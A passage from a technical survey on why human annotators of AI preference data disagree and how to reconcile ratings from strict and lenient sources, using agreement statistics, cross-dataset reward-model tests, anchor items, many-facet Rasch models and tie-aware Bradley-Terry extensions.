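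*PO-EMO* (2020), which studies the emotions that poems evoke, found that experts agreed among themselves with a kappa of 0.70. The combined judgement of ten crowd workers had a kappa of only 0.24 with the experts, although combining ten people's judgements should remove much of their random error. In a simplified task with two labels and one shared standard, agreement would be this low only if each worker were right about 56% of the time. It is more plausible that the workers used a different standard from the experts, though workers who were confused by the task would produce much the same result.

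### Random error or personal taste

Low agreement within a population may come from stable differences in taste as well as from mistakes. If half of a crowd always prefers the longer answer and the other half always prefers the shorter one, two randomly chosen members agree half the time, as if everyone were flipping coins. Telling these cases apart requires the same person to judge the same item twice.

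*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) came close to this design. Its 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate course, judged 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half helpful and half harmless. Two people judged each pair, once by rating the responses separately from 1 to 5 and once by comparing them directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

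Agreement between different annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings and 0.40 for direct comparisons. Agreement between the same person's answers in the two formats was 0.50, which suggests some stable taste, or some memory of the earlier answer, but also considerable inconsistency. The items that annotators strongly disagreed about also differed between formats, with an overlap score of 0.25.

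Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure different things. Random error could also explain the results, since careless mistakes would fall on different items each time. No annotator repeated the same format, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Merging the labels barely changed Krippendorff's alpha (0.44 before, 0.45 after), but clearly different standards should have lowered it.

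### When agreement misleads

The careless annotators in the table are safe to pool even though their kappa is only 0.36, because their errors average out. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26, yet the reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels predicted the researchers' comparisons well. Agreement also depends on how close the responses are in quality, so kappas measured on different sets of pairs are not comparable.

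Two sources can agree closely and still use different scales. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), crowd workers' ratings of statements rose with experts' ratings although the two groups used different scales. A developer who pooled the raw numbers would be assuming, without evidence, that equal ratings meant equal truthfulness. Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. Two sources may favour the same response in every pair, one by 95 to 5 and the other by 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry model would learn a score gap of 2.9 from the first and 0.4 from the second.

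Agreement on averages is weak evidence that two sources can be merged. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) ranked six language models twice, using experts' labels and then crowd workers' labels for the same comparisons, and got the same order both times. Jha calculates that the same differences between the groups would change the order of a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86. A reward model learns from individual pairs, where disagreements do not cancel out as they do in a ranking.

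### What annotators disagree about

Jha's comparisons come from MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets with several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one. It has 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two people screened as experts judged each pair, marking a tie, a slight preference or a clear preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that annotators also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons for their choices. They count 227 annotators, although another account gives 189.

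*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to study why annotators disagree. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

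The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of causes of divergence. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
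| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, contrary to the usual assumption that dissenting labels are noise. The table only partly supports this, because almost any two responses differ in length or format. Even if an annotator clicked the wrong button in a hurry, a later reader could find a stylistic reason for the disagreement. The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably helps explain why disagreements between kinds of refusal appear in MultiPref and not in HelpSteer2.

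Several of these causes are questions a rubric could settle, such as how long an answer should be or what a good refusal looks like. If two sources settled those questions differently, their standards would conflict even if each source's annotators agreed perfectly among themselves.

#### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They then measured how confident each model was in whichever response it favoured. A well-calibrated model should be near 0.5 when annotators split evenly. The averages for 500 held-out MultiPref pairs were:

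| Annotators' judgement | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Annotators split | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Split, with clear preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 |

Training on all the labels lowered the model's confidence on all pairs, including those where annotators agreed. The model did not learn which pairs were disputed. On HelpSteer2, the models were only slightly less confident about split pairs than agreed ones (0.722 against 0.751 with majority labels).

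Zhang and colleagues found that looking for small gaps in Bradley-Terry models' scores was slightly worse than guessing at identifying disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair above a random agreed one. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while guessing gives 0.5.

Models that predicted a mean and a variance did better. The version proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.549 on MultiPref, but its accuracy in predicting preferences fell to 53.3%. Zhang and colleagues trained another version to reproduce the full spread of ties, slight preferences and clear preferences, and it reached 0.615 with 66.4% accuracy. This version is still a weak detector, and it needed several labels per pair for training. It could help flag pairs for relabelling, but it cannot replace having people from both populations judge the same items.

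### Do experts and crowds follow different standards?

In MultiPref, two experts and two crowd workers labeled each pair, which makes it possible to test whether the groups differ in random error or in what they consider better. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. A similar comparison on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, was between its own authors and recruited experts. On 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

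Random error could produce as many reversals as these even if both groups shared one standard. Suppose, ignoring ties, that all four annotators share a standard and each errs independently on 18% of pairs. Two experts or two crowd workers would sometimes make the same mistake, so the two groups would choose opposite winners in about 9% of the pairs where each group is unanimous. At that error rate, two experts would disagree on about 30% of all pairs. In MultiPref they disagree on 50.1%, though this figure includes pairs where one expert chose a winner and the other a tie.

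Changes in win rates are just as ambiguous. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. With roughly 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would typically shift a win rate by about 1 point, so some of the change is probably systematic. But a noisier group also shifts win rates systematically, by pulling them all towards 50%.

Jha also had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This could be because the crowd's labels were less random than the experts' or because the crowd's standard was closer to the models'. Jha at first attributed the gap to label noise but withdrew that explanation, because it predicted a larger gap for more consistent judges and their gap was smaller.

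*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators. It finds that most are reliable, but gives less weight to the labels of a substantial minority. Some of these annotators may be careless, but one with unusual tastes could also receive a low estimate for disagreeing with the others.

The published figures show large disagreements among experts, but they don't establish that experts and crowd workers hold different standards. They leave out the kappa between one expert and one crowd worker, which would need to be compared with the kappa within each group on the same pairs. MultiPref has the labels needed to calculate all three.

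### Training on one source and testing on another

Most preference datasets do not allow the shared-item test. Jha found that PRISM, for example, assigned each conversation to a single participant. Cross-testing works without shared items because a reward model trained on one source predicts preferences for the other source's pairs.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, ran such a test on five sets of human comparisons: the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, and sets covering summaries (Summarize), answers to questions with web sources (WebGPT) and open-ended conversations with an assistant (OASST1). They trained a separate reward model on each set, always starting from the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia, and measured its accuracy on all five test sets.

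Training on one source lowered accuracy on others below that of the starting model, which is a stronger result than a failure to transfer. A starting model with an untrained scoring layer would normally be near 50%, and a reward model that had learned nothing relevant should stay there. Falling below that level means the model learned something that makes it disagree with the other test set's labels more often than it agrees.

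The main conflict appears to be between the harmlessness data and the other four sources. On the harmlessness test set, training on any of those four shifted the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses in a different direction from training on harmlessness data. The four models' scores still differed in size and spread, so sources can shift the gaps in the same direction without sharing a scale.

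Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, compared sources whose annotators were internet users. They took 800,000 pairs of replies from each of three forums, counted the reply with more net upvotes as preferred, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a separate reward model on each forum's pairs. They also trained one on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives the models' accuracy on outside benchmarks. PPE-Human contains choices by Arena users, and PPE-Objective contains questions with checkable answers.

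| Benchmark | Trained on StackExchange | Trained on its mathematics board only | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

StackExchange did best among the full forums on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues then tested models trained on StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2 on one another's data, and StackExchange again transferred best among the forums. Quora beats Reddit by 5.1 points on PPE-Human but trails it by 8.0 on RewardBench, so a developer who used only one of those benchmarks to choose between them could easily pick the wrong one for the target preferences.

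Most surprisingly, the model trained only on votes for mathematical answers, from the mathematics board, predicts general human preferences as well as the one trained on all of StackExchange. Preferences can therefore transfer between subjects, at least when the voters reward similar qualities.

#### Reading a cross-test table

A low cross-test score can have causes other than conflicting standards. The test prompts may be unfamiliar to the model, the responses may be nearly equal in quality, or the test labels may contain many errors. Wang and colleagues coloured their cross-test table separately for each test set because some sets were harder than others.

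Suppose a model trained on source A gets 80% on A's test set and 62% on B's, while a model trained on B gets 65% on B's. Most of the first model's 18-point drop comes from the difficulty of B's test set, where even B's own model beats chance by only 15 points and A's model beats it by 12. Models should therefore be compared on the same test set before anyone concludes that the sources' standards differ.

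Unfamiliar prompts and noisy test labels push accuracy towards 50%, but not normally below it. The below-chance results from training a model on one half of HH-RLHF and testing it on the other are therefore more informative than an ordinary drop in accuracy. These results still do not prove that the annotators would disagree about any particular pair. A model might learn from the helpfulness data that longer answers win, then fail on the harmlessness data because the longer answers there tend to be the harmful ones. The same annotator could agree with the labels in both halves.

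*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly a dataset's labels favour particular traits, with positive numbers for traits that tend to win. Verbosity scores 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in a set of general arena comparisons. Politeness scores 0.14 and 0.15 in the first two but only 0.01 in the arena data. These differences are worth checking before merging, but the scores also depend on which responses people had to choose from. If the polite responses in one dataset came from a stronger model, politeness would appear to win even if nobody cared about it.

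A single model may be able to learn from two sources even when a model trained on one predicts the other poorly. When Zeng and colleagues pooled their five datasets, the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the pool did worse on every source than the best single-source model. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the pooled model beat the best single-source model on OASST1, WebGPT and Summarize. A larger model may be better at inferring from the prompt which kind of judgement to predict.

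Zeng and colleagues found that the pooled model's probabilities were less reliable than those of the best single-source models. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.0081 to 0.0182 on helpfulness and from 0.0225 to 0.0386 on harmlessness. The researchers propose a reweighting method to reduce this error.

If a cross-test suggests a conflict, a developer can draw a few hundred pairs from each source and have at least two people from each population label every pair. Both populations then judge the same prompts and responses, so any remaining difference comes from the people or their instructions. Separating these two causes would require some annotators from each population to use the other's rubric. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate near 68% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a developer could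 distinguish it from 90% but not from 71%.

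## Putting ratings from strict and lenient annotators on one scale

Suppose a strict crowd's ratings average 2.5 out of 5 and a lenient crowd's average 4.2. The strict crowd rates response C a 3, and the lenient crowd rates response D a 4, so D ranks higher on the raw ratings. Centring subtracts each crowd's average from its ratings, which leaves C at +0.5 and D at −0.2, so C now ranks higher. Z-scoring also divides each centred rating by the standard deviation of that crowd's ratings, which corrects for a crowd that uses only a narrow part of the scale.

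Centring works if both crowds rated equally good responses. But the crowd that gave higher ratings may have seen responses from a stronger language model. If the two crowds are equally strict, the whole 1.7-point gap is a real difference in quality, and centring erases it. A reward model trained on the centred ratings would learn that a typical response from the weak model is as good as a typical response from the strong one. Z-scores can also erase a real difference in spread, because a crowd that saw both excellent and terrible responses will give widely spread ratings even if it uses the scale the same way as the other crowd.

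If severity accounts for s of the 1.7 points, the strict crowd would have rated D about 4 − s. D is therefore better than C if s is below 1, and worse if s is above 1. When each crowd rated only its own responses, the ratings do not determine s, and collecting more of them the same way does not help.

### Anchor items and random assignment

Anchor items are items that several populations label. Suppose both crowds rate the same 100 responses, and the strict crowd averages 2.9 on them while the lenient crowd averages 3.5. The difference in severity then accounts for 0.6 points of the 1.7-point gap, and the other 1.1 points reflect better responses. D gets 3.4 on the strict crowd's scale, so the raw order was right and centring would have reversed it.

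Randomly assigning responses to crowds also solves the problem, because both crowds then see responses of the same average quality, apart from chance, and centring is safe. A developer has to arrange this before labelling starts, but can still use anchors to align two finished datasets if the original annotators are available. Anchors also estimate the severity gap more precisely for the same number of ratings. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1, 100 randomly assigned responses per crowd give the gap with a standard error of 0.14. If the difference between the two crowds' ratings of the same response has a standard deviation of 0.8, 100 anchors rated by both crowds give it with a standard error of 0.08.

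Centring each annotator separately is riskier than centring whole crowds. With only five ratings, an annotator's average is typically off by about 0.45 because of which responses they happened to rate. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting that average adds nearly as much error as it removes. A better correction subtracts only part of the annotator's deviation from the overall average. The best fraction to subtract is nv / (nv + σ²), where n is the number of ratings, v the variance of severity and σ² the variance of one annotator's ratings. With these figures, it is 56% for five ratings and 96% for a hundred. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 machine-learning conference ICML, on correcting reviewers' scores: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

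Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much anchors help. Twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations reflected almost none of the differences in severity.

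Sunkavalli then subtracted each model's average error on a set of anchor essays and tested the result on 400 others. The typical error (root mean square) fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Correcting the spread as well as the average lowered the error to 154. Matching the two distributions percentile by percentile did worse, at 178, because 100 anchors were too few for such a flexible correction. Most of the error remained with every method. The models disagreed with the human graders about which essays were better, and the human scores also contain mistakes.

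A single offset is also too simple if severity varies with quality. The models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human graders on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artifact, since the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a human marked too low by accident. To check for this, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays with two independent human ratings, sorted the essays by one rating, and compared the models' scores with the other. The models still compressed the scale on two sets but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

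Severity depended on the rubric too. When the models gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of quality, and annotators should rate them under the same rubric as the data the anchors will be used to correct.

Datasets with different numerical ranges need similar care, because halving ratings out of 10 may not make them comparable to ratings out of 5. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After conversion to a common range, each model's scores on the three scales agreed closely for tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. They agreed much less for summaries and chatbot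 answers. Random variation may explain part of this, because the models ran at a setting where the same prompt can produce different scores.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Real datasets often have hundreds of annotators, and any two of them may share only a few responses. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates everyone's severity and every response's quality together. Suppose annotators rate each response on several questions, such as accuracy and clarity. For response n, question i, annotator j and rating k, the model is

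log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ.

- θₙ is the quality of the response.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hard it is to earn a high rating on it.
- ρⱼ is the annotator's severity.
- τₖ is the threshold for moving up from rating k − 1 to rating k.

If an annotator is choosing between a 3 and a 4, the chance of a 4 is σ(θ − (δ + ρ + τ)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed threshold, δ + ρ + τ, in place of the rival response's score.

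For example, take a question with difficulty 0 and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 between the ratings 1 to 5. A response of quality 1 gets an average of 3.0 from a strict annotator with ρ = 1, and 4.5 from a lenient one with ρ = −1. A response of quality 3 gets 4.5 from the strict annotator and 4.9 from the lenient one. The gap between the annotators shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.4 because the lenient one cannot go above 5, but centring would subtract the same number in both cases.

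Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. At the best fit, each annotator's predicted ratings add up to the total they actually gave, and the same holds for each response and each question. The win-rate equation behind the Borda theorem has the same form. One way to find this fit is to start from a guess, then raise the severity of annotators whose actual totals are below the predicted ones and lower it for those whose totals are above. The values for responses, questions and thresholds are adjusted similarly, and the process repeats until the totals match.

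Adding 1 to every θ and every ρ changes no prediction, so a convention has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average severity to 0. If two crowds have no responses in common, adding 1 to every θ and ρ in only one crowd also changes no prediction, so the model cannot distinguish a lenient crowd from one that saw better responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, stress that several ratings per response are not enough if separate groups of annotators rate separate sets of responses. But the links between annotators can be indirect. If annotator 1 shares responses with annotator 2, and annotator 2 shares others with annotator 3, the model can compare all three.

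Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for summarisation research. Fifteen trained annotators scored news article summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 methods, including language models, human writers and copying an article's first three sentences. The researchers gave each annotator separate thresholds because widely spaced thresholds indicate that someone keeps to the middle of the scale. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe, and one of the severe annotators also avoided the extremes.

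By raw average rating, T5 ranked first among the language models and a model trained on human-written news summaries ranked second. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to some methods happening to get harsh or lenient annotators. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's design, because most annotators rated all 19 summaries of each article they saw, which should have given every method a similar mix of annotators.

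The new ranking may be due more to how the researchers fitted the model. They could not estimate a version that covered all 19 methods at once, so they fitted each method separately, and separate fits may not share a zero point. No outside measure of quality shows which ranking is right, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. It still shows how a developer can find annotators who need retraining.

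### Differences that a severity term cannot correct

The standard model rests on strong assumptions about people. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it treats all annotators as equally consistent and each annotator's severity as the same for everything they rate. Their own version relaxes both assumptions. It multiplies the gap between quality and hurdle by a slope for each annotator and question, adds a separate bias for each pairing of annotator and response, and lets a rating depend on the response that the annotator saw just before. The extra terms need plenty of ratings to estimate. (How to measure consistency when annotators make comparisons is a separate problem.)

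Differences in annotators' standards are harder to correct than differences in severity. Suppose an annotator who puts accuracy first rates the two answers about the dog and the cat 4 and 2, while one who wants easy advice rates them 2 and 4. Both annotators average 3, so the Rasch model estimates equal severities and makes no correction. It then estimates the same quality for both answers, even though each annotator preferred one of them.

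Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared language models with people and found differences in both severity and standard. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions. Nine range from mild (is the comment disrespectful?) to extreme (does it call for genocide?), and the tenth asks whether the comment is hate speech. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

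The researchers first fitted a Rasch model to the language models' ratings alone. Its ranking of the comments from least to most hateful had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the ranking on the human scale. To compare the spacing of the questions, they shifted the human scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The mild questions then had similar difficulties on both scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the language models' scale.

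Next they placed the language models on the human scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at their human values and estimated only severities and thresholds. All nine models had a lower severity than the median person. A higher rating in this corpus means a more hateful comment, so a model with low severity flags comments more readily. Among a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily.

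The thresholds between categories were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, even though the language models agreed closely on most questions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 for violence). Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than moving from the category below to "agree". When it doesn't, "agree" is never the most likely rating for any comment, so the five categories don't mark five distinct levels. The usual remedy is to merge categories. The corpus's creators had already cut the genocide question from five categories to two because people did not use the five in order either.

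Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of language model and question, to see whether a model was stricter on some questions than its overall severity would predict. Thirty of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After reading individual cases, the researchers suggest that the models take the extreme questions literally and apply the hate speech label broadly.

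That is a difference in standard, and the researchers could see it only because the corpus has ten questions. If annotators had answered just the hate speech question, it would have looked like low severity. Severity also varied with the target of a comment: all nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted. Subtracting one number per model would leave that bias in the data.

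In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined the errors that remain after adjusting for rater severity. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open-weight language models. They then measured how far each summary's actual ratings on each question were from the Rasch predictions. The correlation between the two groups was 0.37 for their estimates of quality but only 0.15 for the sizes of their remaining errors. With just the three human experts and the larger language models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for the errors.

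The language models' errors were largest on whether a summary was consistent with its article, whereas people's were largest on coherence. These errors reflect more than disagreement among annotators, because the statistical model gives each summary a single quality for all four questions. A fluent summary with a false claim will produce large errors even if every annotator gives it the same ratings.

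### Should developers keep only the rankings?

All these corrections rely on assumptions about how annotators turn quality into numbers. A popular alternative is to discard the numbers and keep only each annotator's ranking, which will be correct as long as the annotator gives better responses higher numbers. But each ranking only compares responses rated by the same person. If one annotator rates only A and another rates only B, a developer using only rankings has to guess which is better.

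Wang and Shah proved that one can do better than guessing. They assume only that each annotator's rating is an increasing function of true quality. The functions are unknown, can differ in any way between annotators, and may even be chosen by an adversary. A coin toss determines which annotator rates which response.

Choosing the response with the higher rating does not always beat guessing. Suppose the strict annotator would give A a 2 and B a 1, and the lenient annotator would give them a 5 and a 4. Whichever response the lenient annotator rates gets the higher rating, so the rule is right only in the half of cases where the coin sends A to that annotator. A fixed rule that sometimes chooses the lower-rated response fails in other cases, for example when both annotators use the same scale. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case.

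Their solution is to choose at random but favour the higher-rated response, more strongly when the gap is larger. If the ratings differ by d, the rule picks the higher-rated response with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2, where w rises with d but stays below 1, for example w(d) = d / (1 + d).

In the example, if the strict annotator rates A, the ratings are 2 for A and 4 for B. The gap is 2, so w is 2/3, and the rule picks A, the correct choice, with probability 1/6. If the lenient annotator rates A, the ratings are 5 for A and 1 for B, and the rule picks A with probability 0.9. Averaged over the two cases, the rule is correct 53% of the time.

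The proof is short. Let f and g be the two annotators' functions, and suppose A is truly better. Depending on the coin, A's lead over B is either f(A) − g(B) or g(A) − f(B). The two possible leads add up to

[f(A) − f(B)] + [g(A) − g(B)],

which is positive because both annotators would rate A above B. If one lead is negative, the other must therefore be positive and larger. The rule trusts large gaps more than small ones, so it gains more in the good case than it loses in the bad one.

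Wang and Shah extend the result to longer rankings and to tests in which many people each rate one of two items. In those tests, choosing the item with the higher average or median rating can also fail to beat guessing. For longer rankings, when every possible true order is equally likely, their method recovers the exact order more often than any method that uses only rankings. The ratings therefore contain usable information even if nobody knows how the annotators' scales relate.

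But the rule can be only slightly better than guessing. In a simulation where true values lay between 0 and 1 and one annotator's ratings were one point too high, it made about 9% fewer errors. When both annotators were perfectly calibrated, it made about a quarter fewer, though choosing the higher-rated item would have made none. The guarantee also depends on the coin toss, which pooled datasets lack if each crowd rated a different model's responses.

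Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. In quick crowdsourced tasks, people's ratings may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to collect, so direct comparisons remain sensible for much preference labelling. The theorem matters more to a developer who already has ratings and is about to discard them. The developer might also combine those ratings with comparisons later.

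### Using annotators' written explanations

If annotators explained their ratings, a developer can use the explanations to work out what each rating meant. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked crowd workers to rate answers to questions about news articles as "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and to explain their choice. Two workers often noticed the same omission but disagreed about whether it was minor or major. A severity correction would attribute the disagreement to a general difference between the workers, although their explanations show that they saw the same fault in the answer.

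The researchers gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label and explanation, and any sentences the worker had marked as missing. GPT-4 converted each judgement into a score from 0 to 100 using a rubric that deducts 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. To test the scores, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgements. The table shows the average distance from the experts' mean score.

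| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for each label (100, 70, 30, 0) | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Average of GPT-4's rubric scores for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 with the rubric came closest overall, but replacing each label with GPT-4's average score for it (about 79 for "missing minor" and 51 for "missing major") did nearly as well, as the last row shows. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the bad spacing of the fixed scores rather than from reading individual explanations. For major omissions, the fixed scores were the most accurate, and even the experts agreed poorly with one another on these cases.

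The average rank correlation between two workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after, and Wadhwa and colleagues wanted to keep real differences of opinion. The method's main advantage over the Rasch model is that it does not require workers to rate the same responses, so it can work with a single rating. Designers can also write the rubric after labelling ends to move old ratings closer to their target preferences. But a worker who never checked an answer's facts will not mention a factual error in the explanation, and no later rubric can recover it.

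## Combining ratings, comparisons and strength of preference

A developer may want to train a single reward model on ratings from one crowd and comparisons from another. The quickest way is to turn the ratings into pairs by marking the higher-rated response as preferred. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers did this with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on four attributes. They averaged the attribute scores, marked the response with the highest average as preferred, and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. The resulting pair no longer shows whether the preferred response scored higher by a quarter of a point or by six points, or whether it did better on honesty or on following instructions.

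### What conversion loses

When one annotator rates both responses in a pair, severity cancels because it lowers both ratings by the same amount. It does not cancel in pairs built across annotators. Suppose an annotator with severity ρ gives a response of quality q the rating q − ρ. If annotator 1 rates A and annotator 2 rates B, the difference is

q_A − q_B − (ρ₁ − ρ₂).

Suppose annotator 1 rates response A and annotator 2 rates response B. If A is better by 0.5 points but annotator 1 is stricter by 1 point, B gets the higher rating and wins the comparison. More pairs do not help if a strict crowd rated one language model's responses and a lenient crowd rated another's, because every pair built across the two crowds is biased toward the second model. The reward model then learns to favour that model's style. A developer should build pairs only within one annotator's ratings, or correct for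 differences in severity before pairing.

Comparing two responses by their average ratings cancels out differences in annotator severity only if the same people contribute to both averages. In HelpSteer2, each response's final rating is an average taken after removing outliers. If the outliers removed for responses A and B come from different people, the difference between the two averages partly reflects how severe those annotators are.

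Equal ratings also hide real preferences. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Some ties occur because a lenient annotator who gives a good answer the top rating can't rate an excellent one higher.

How a source treats ties changes the score gaps that a reward model learns from it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow for ties. In the older one, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, A wins with probability σ(Δ − log θ) and B wins with probability σ(−Δ − log θ), where Δ is A's lead in score. Otherwise they tie, and a higher θ makes ties more likely. With θ = 5 and a true gap of 2, A wins 59.6% of the time, B wins 2.6%, and the rest are ties. A developer who drops the ties will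 fit a gap of log(59.6/2.6), or 3.1. If annotators must choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the fitted gap is only 1.3. A reward model can therefore learn gaps that differ by a factor of more than two from sources with identical preferences.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that forcing annotators to choose at random between tied responses always shrinks the gap. But forced choices may not be random. Under the HelpSteer2 instructions, annotators choose the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so a model trained on those labels learns to favour brevity. If annotators can record ties, a developer can train on them directly. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on a reward model for generated video, plain Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while a loss that includes ties shrinks those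 gaps towards zero.

Scores learned from pairwise comparisons don't indicate the absolute level of quality. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons scored the responses in RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. Scores from their regression models mostly stay within the annotators' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer needs scores like these to discard all training examples below a given level of quality.

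### The same responses, rated and compared

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference because no public dataset had both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Each annotator first rated two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

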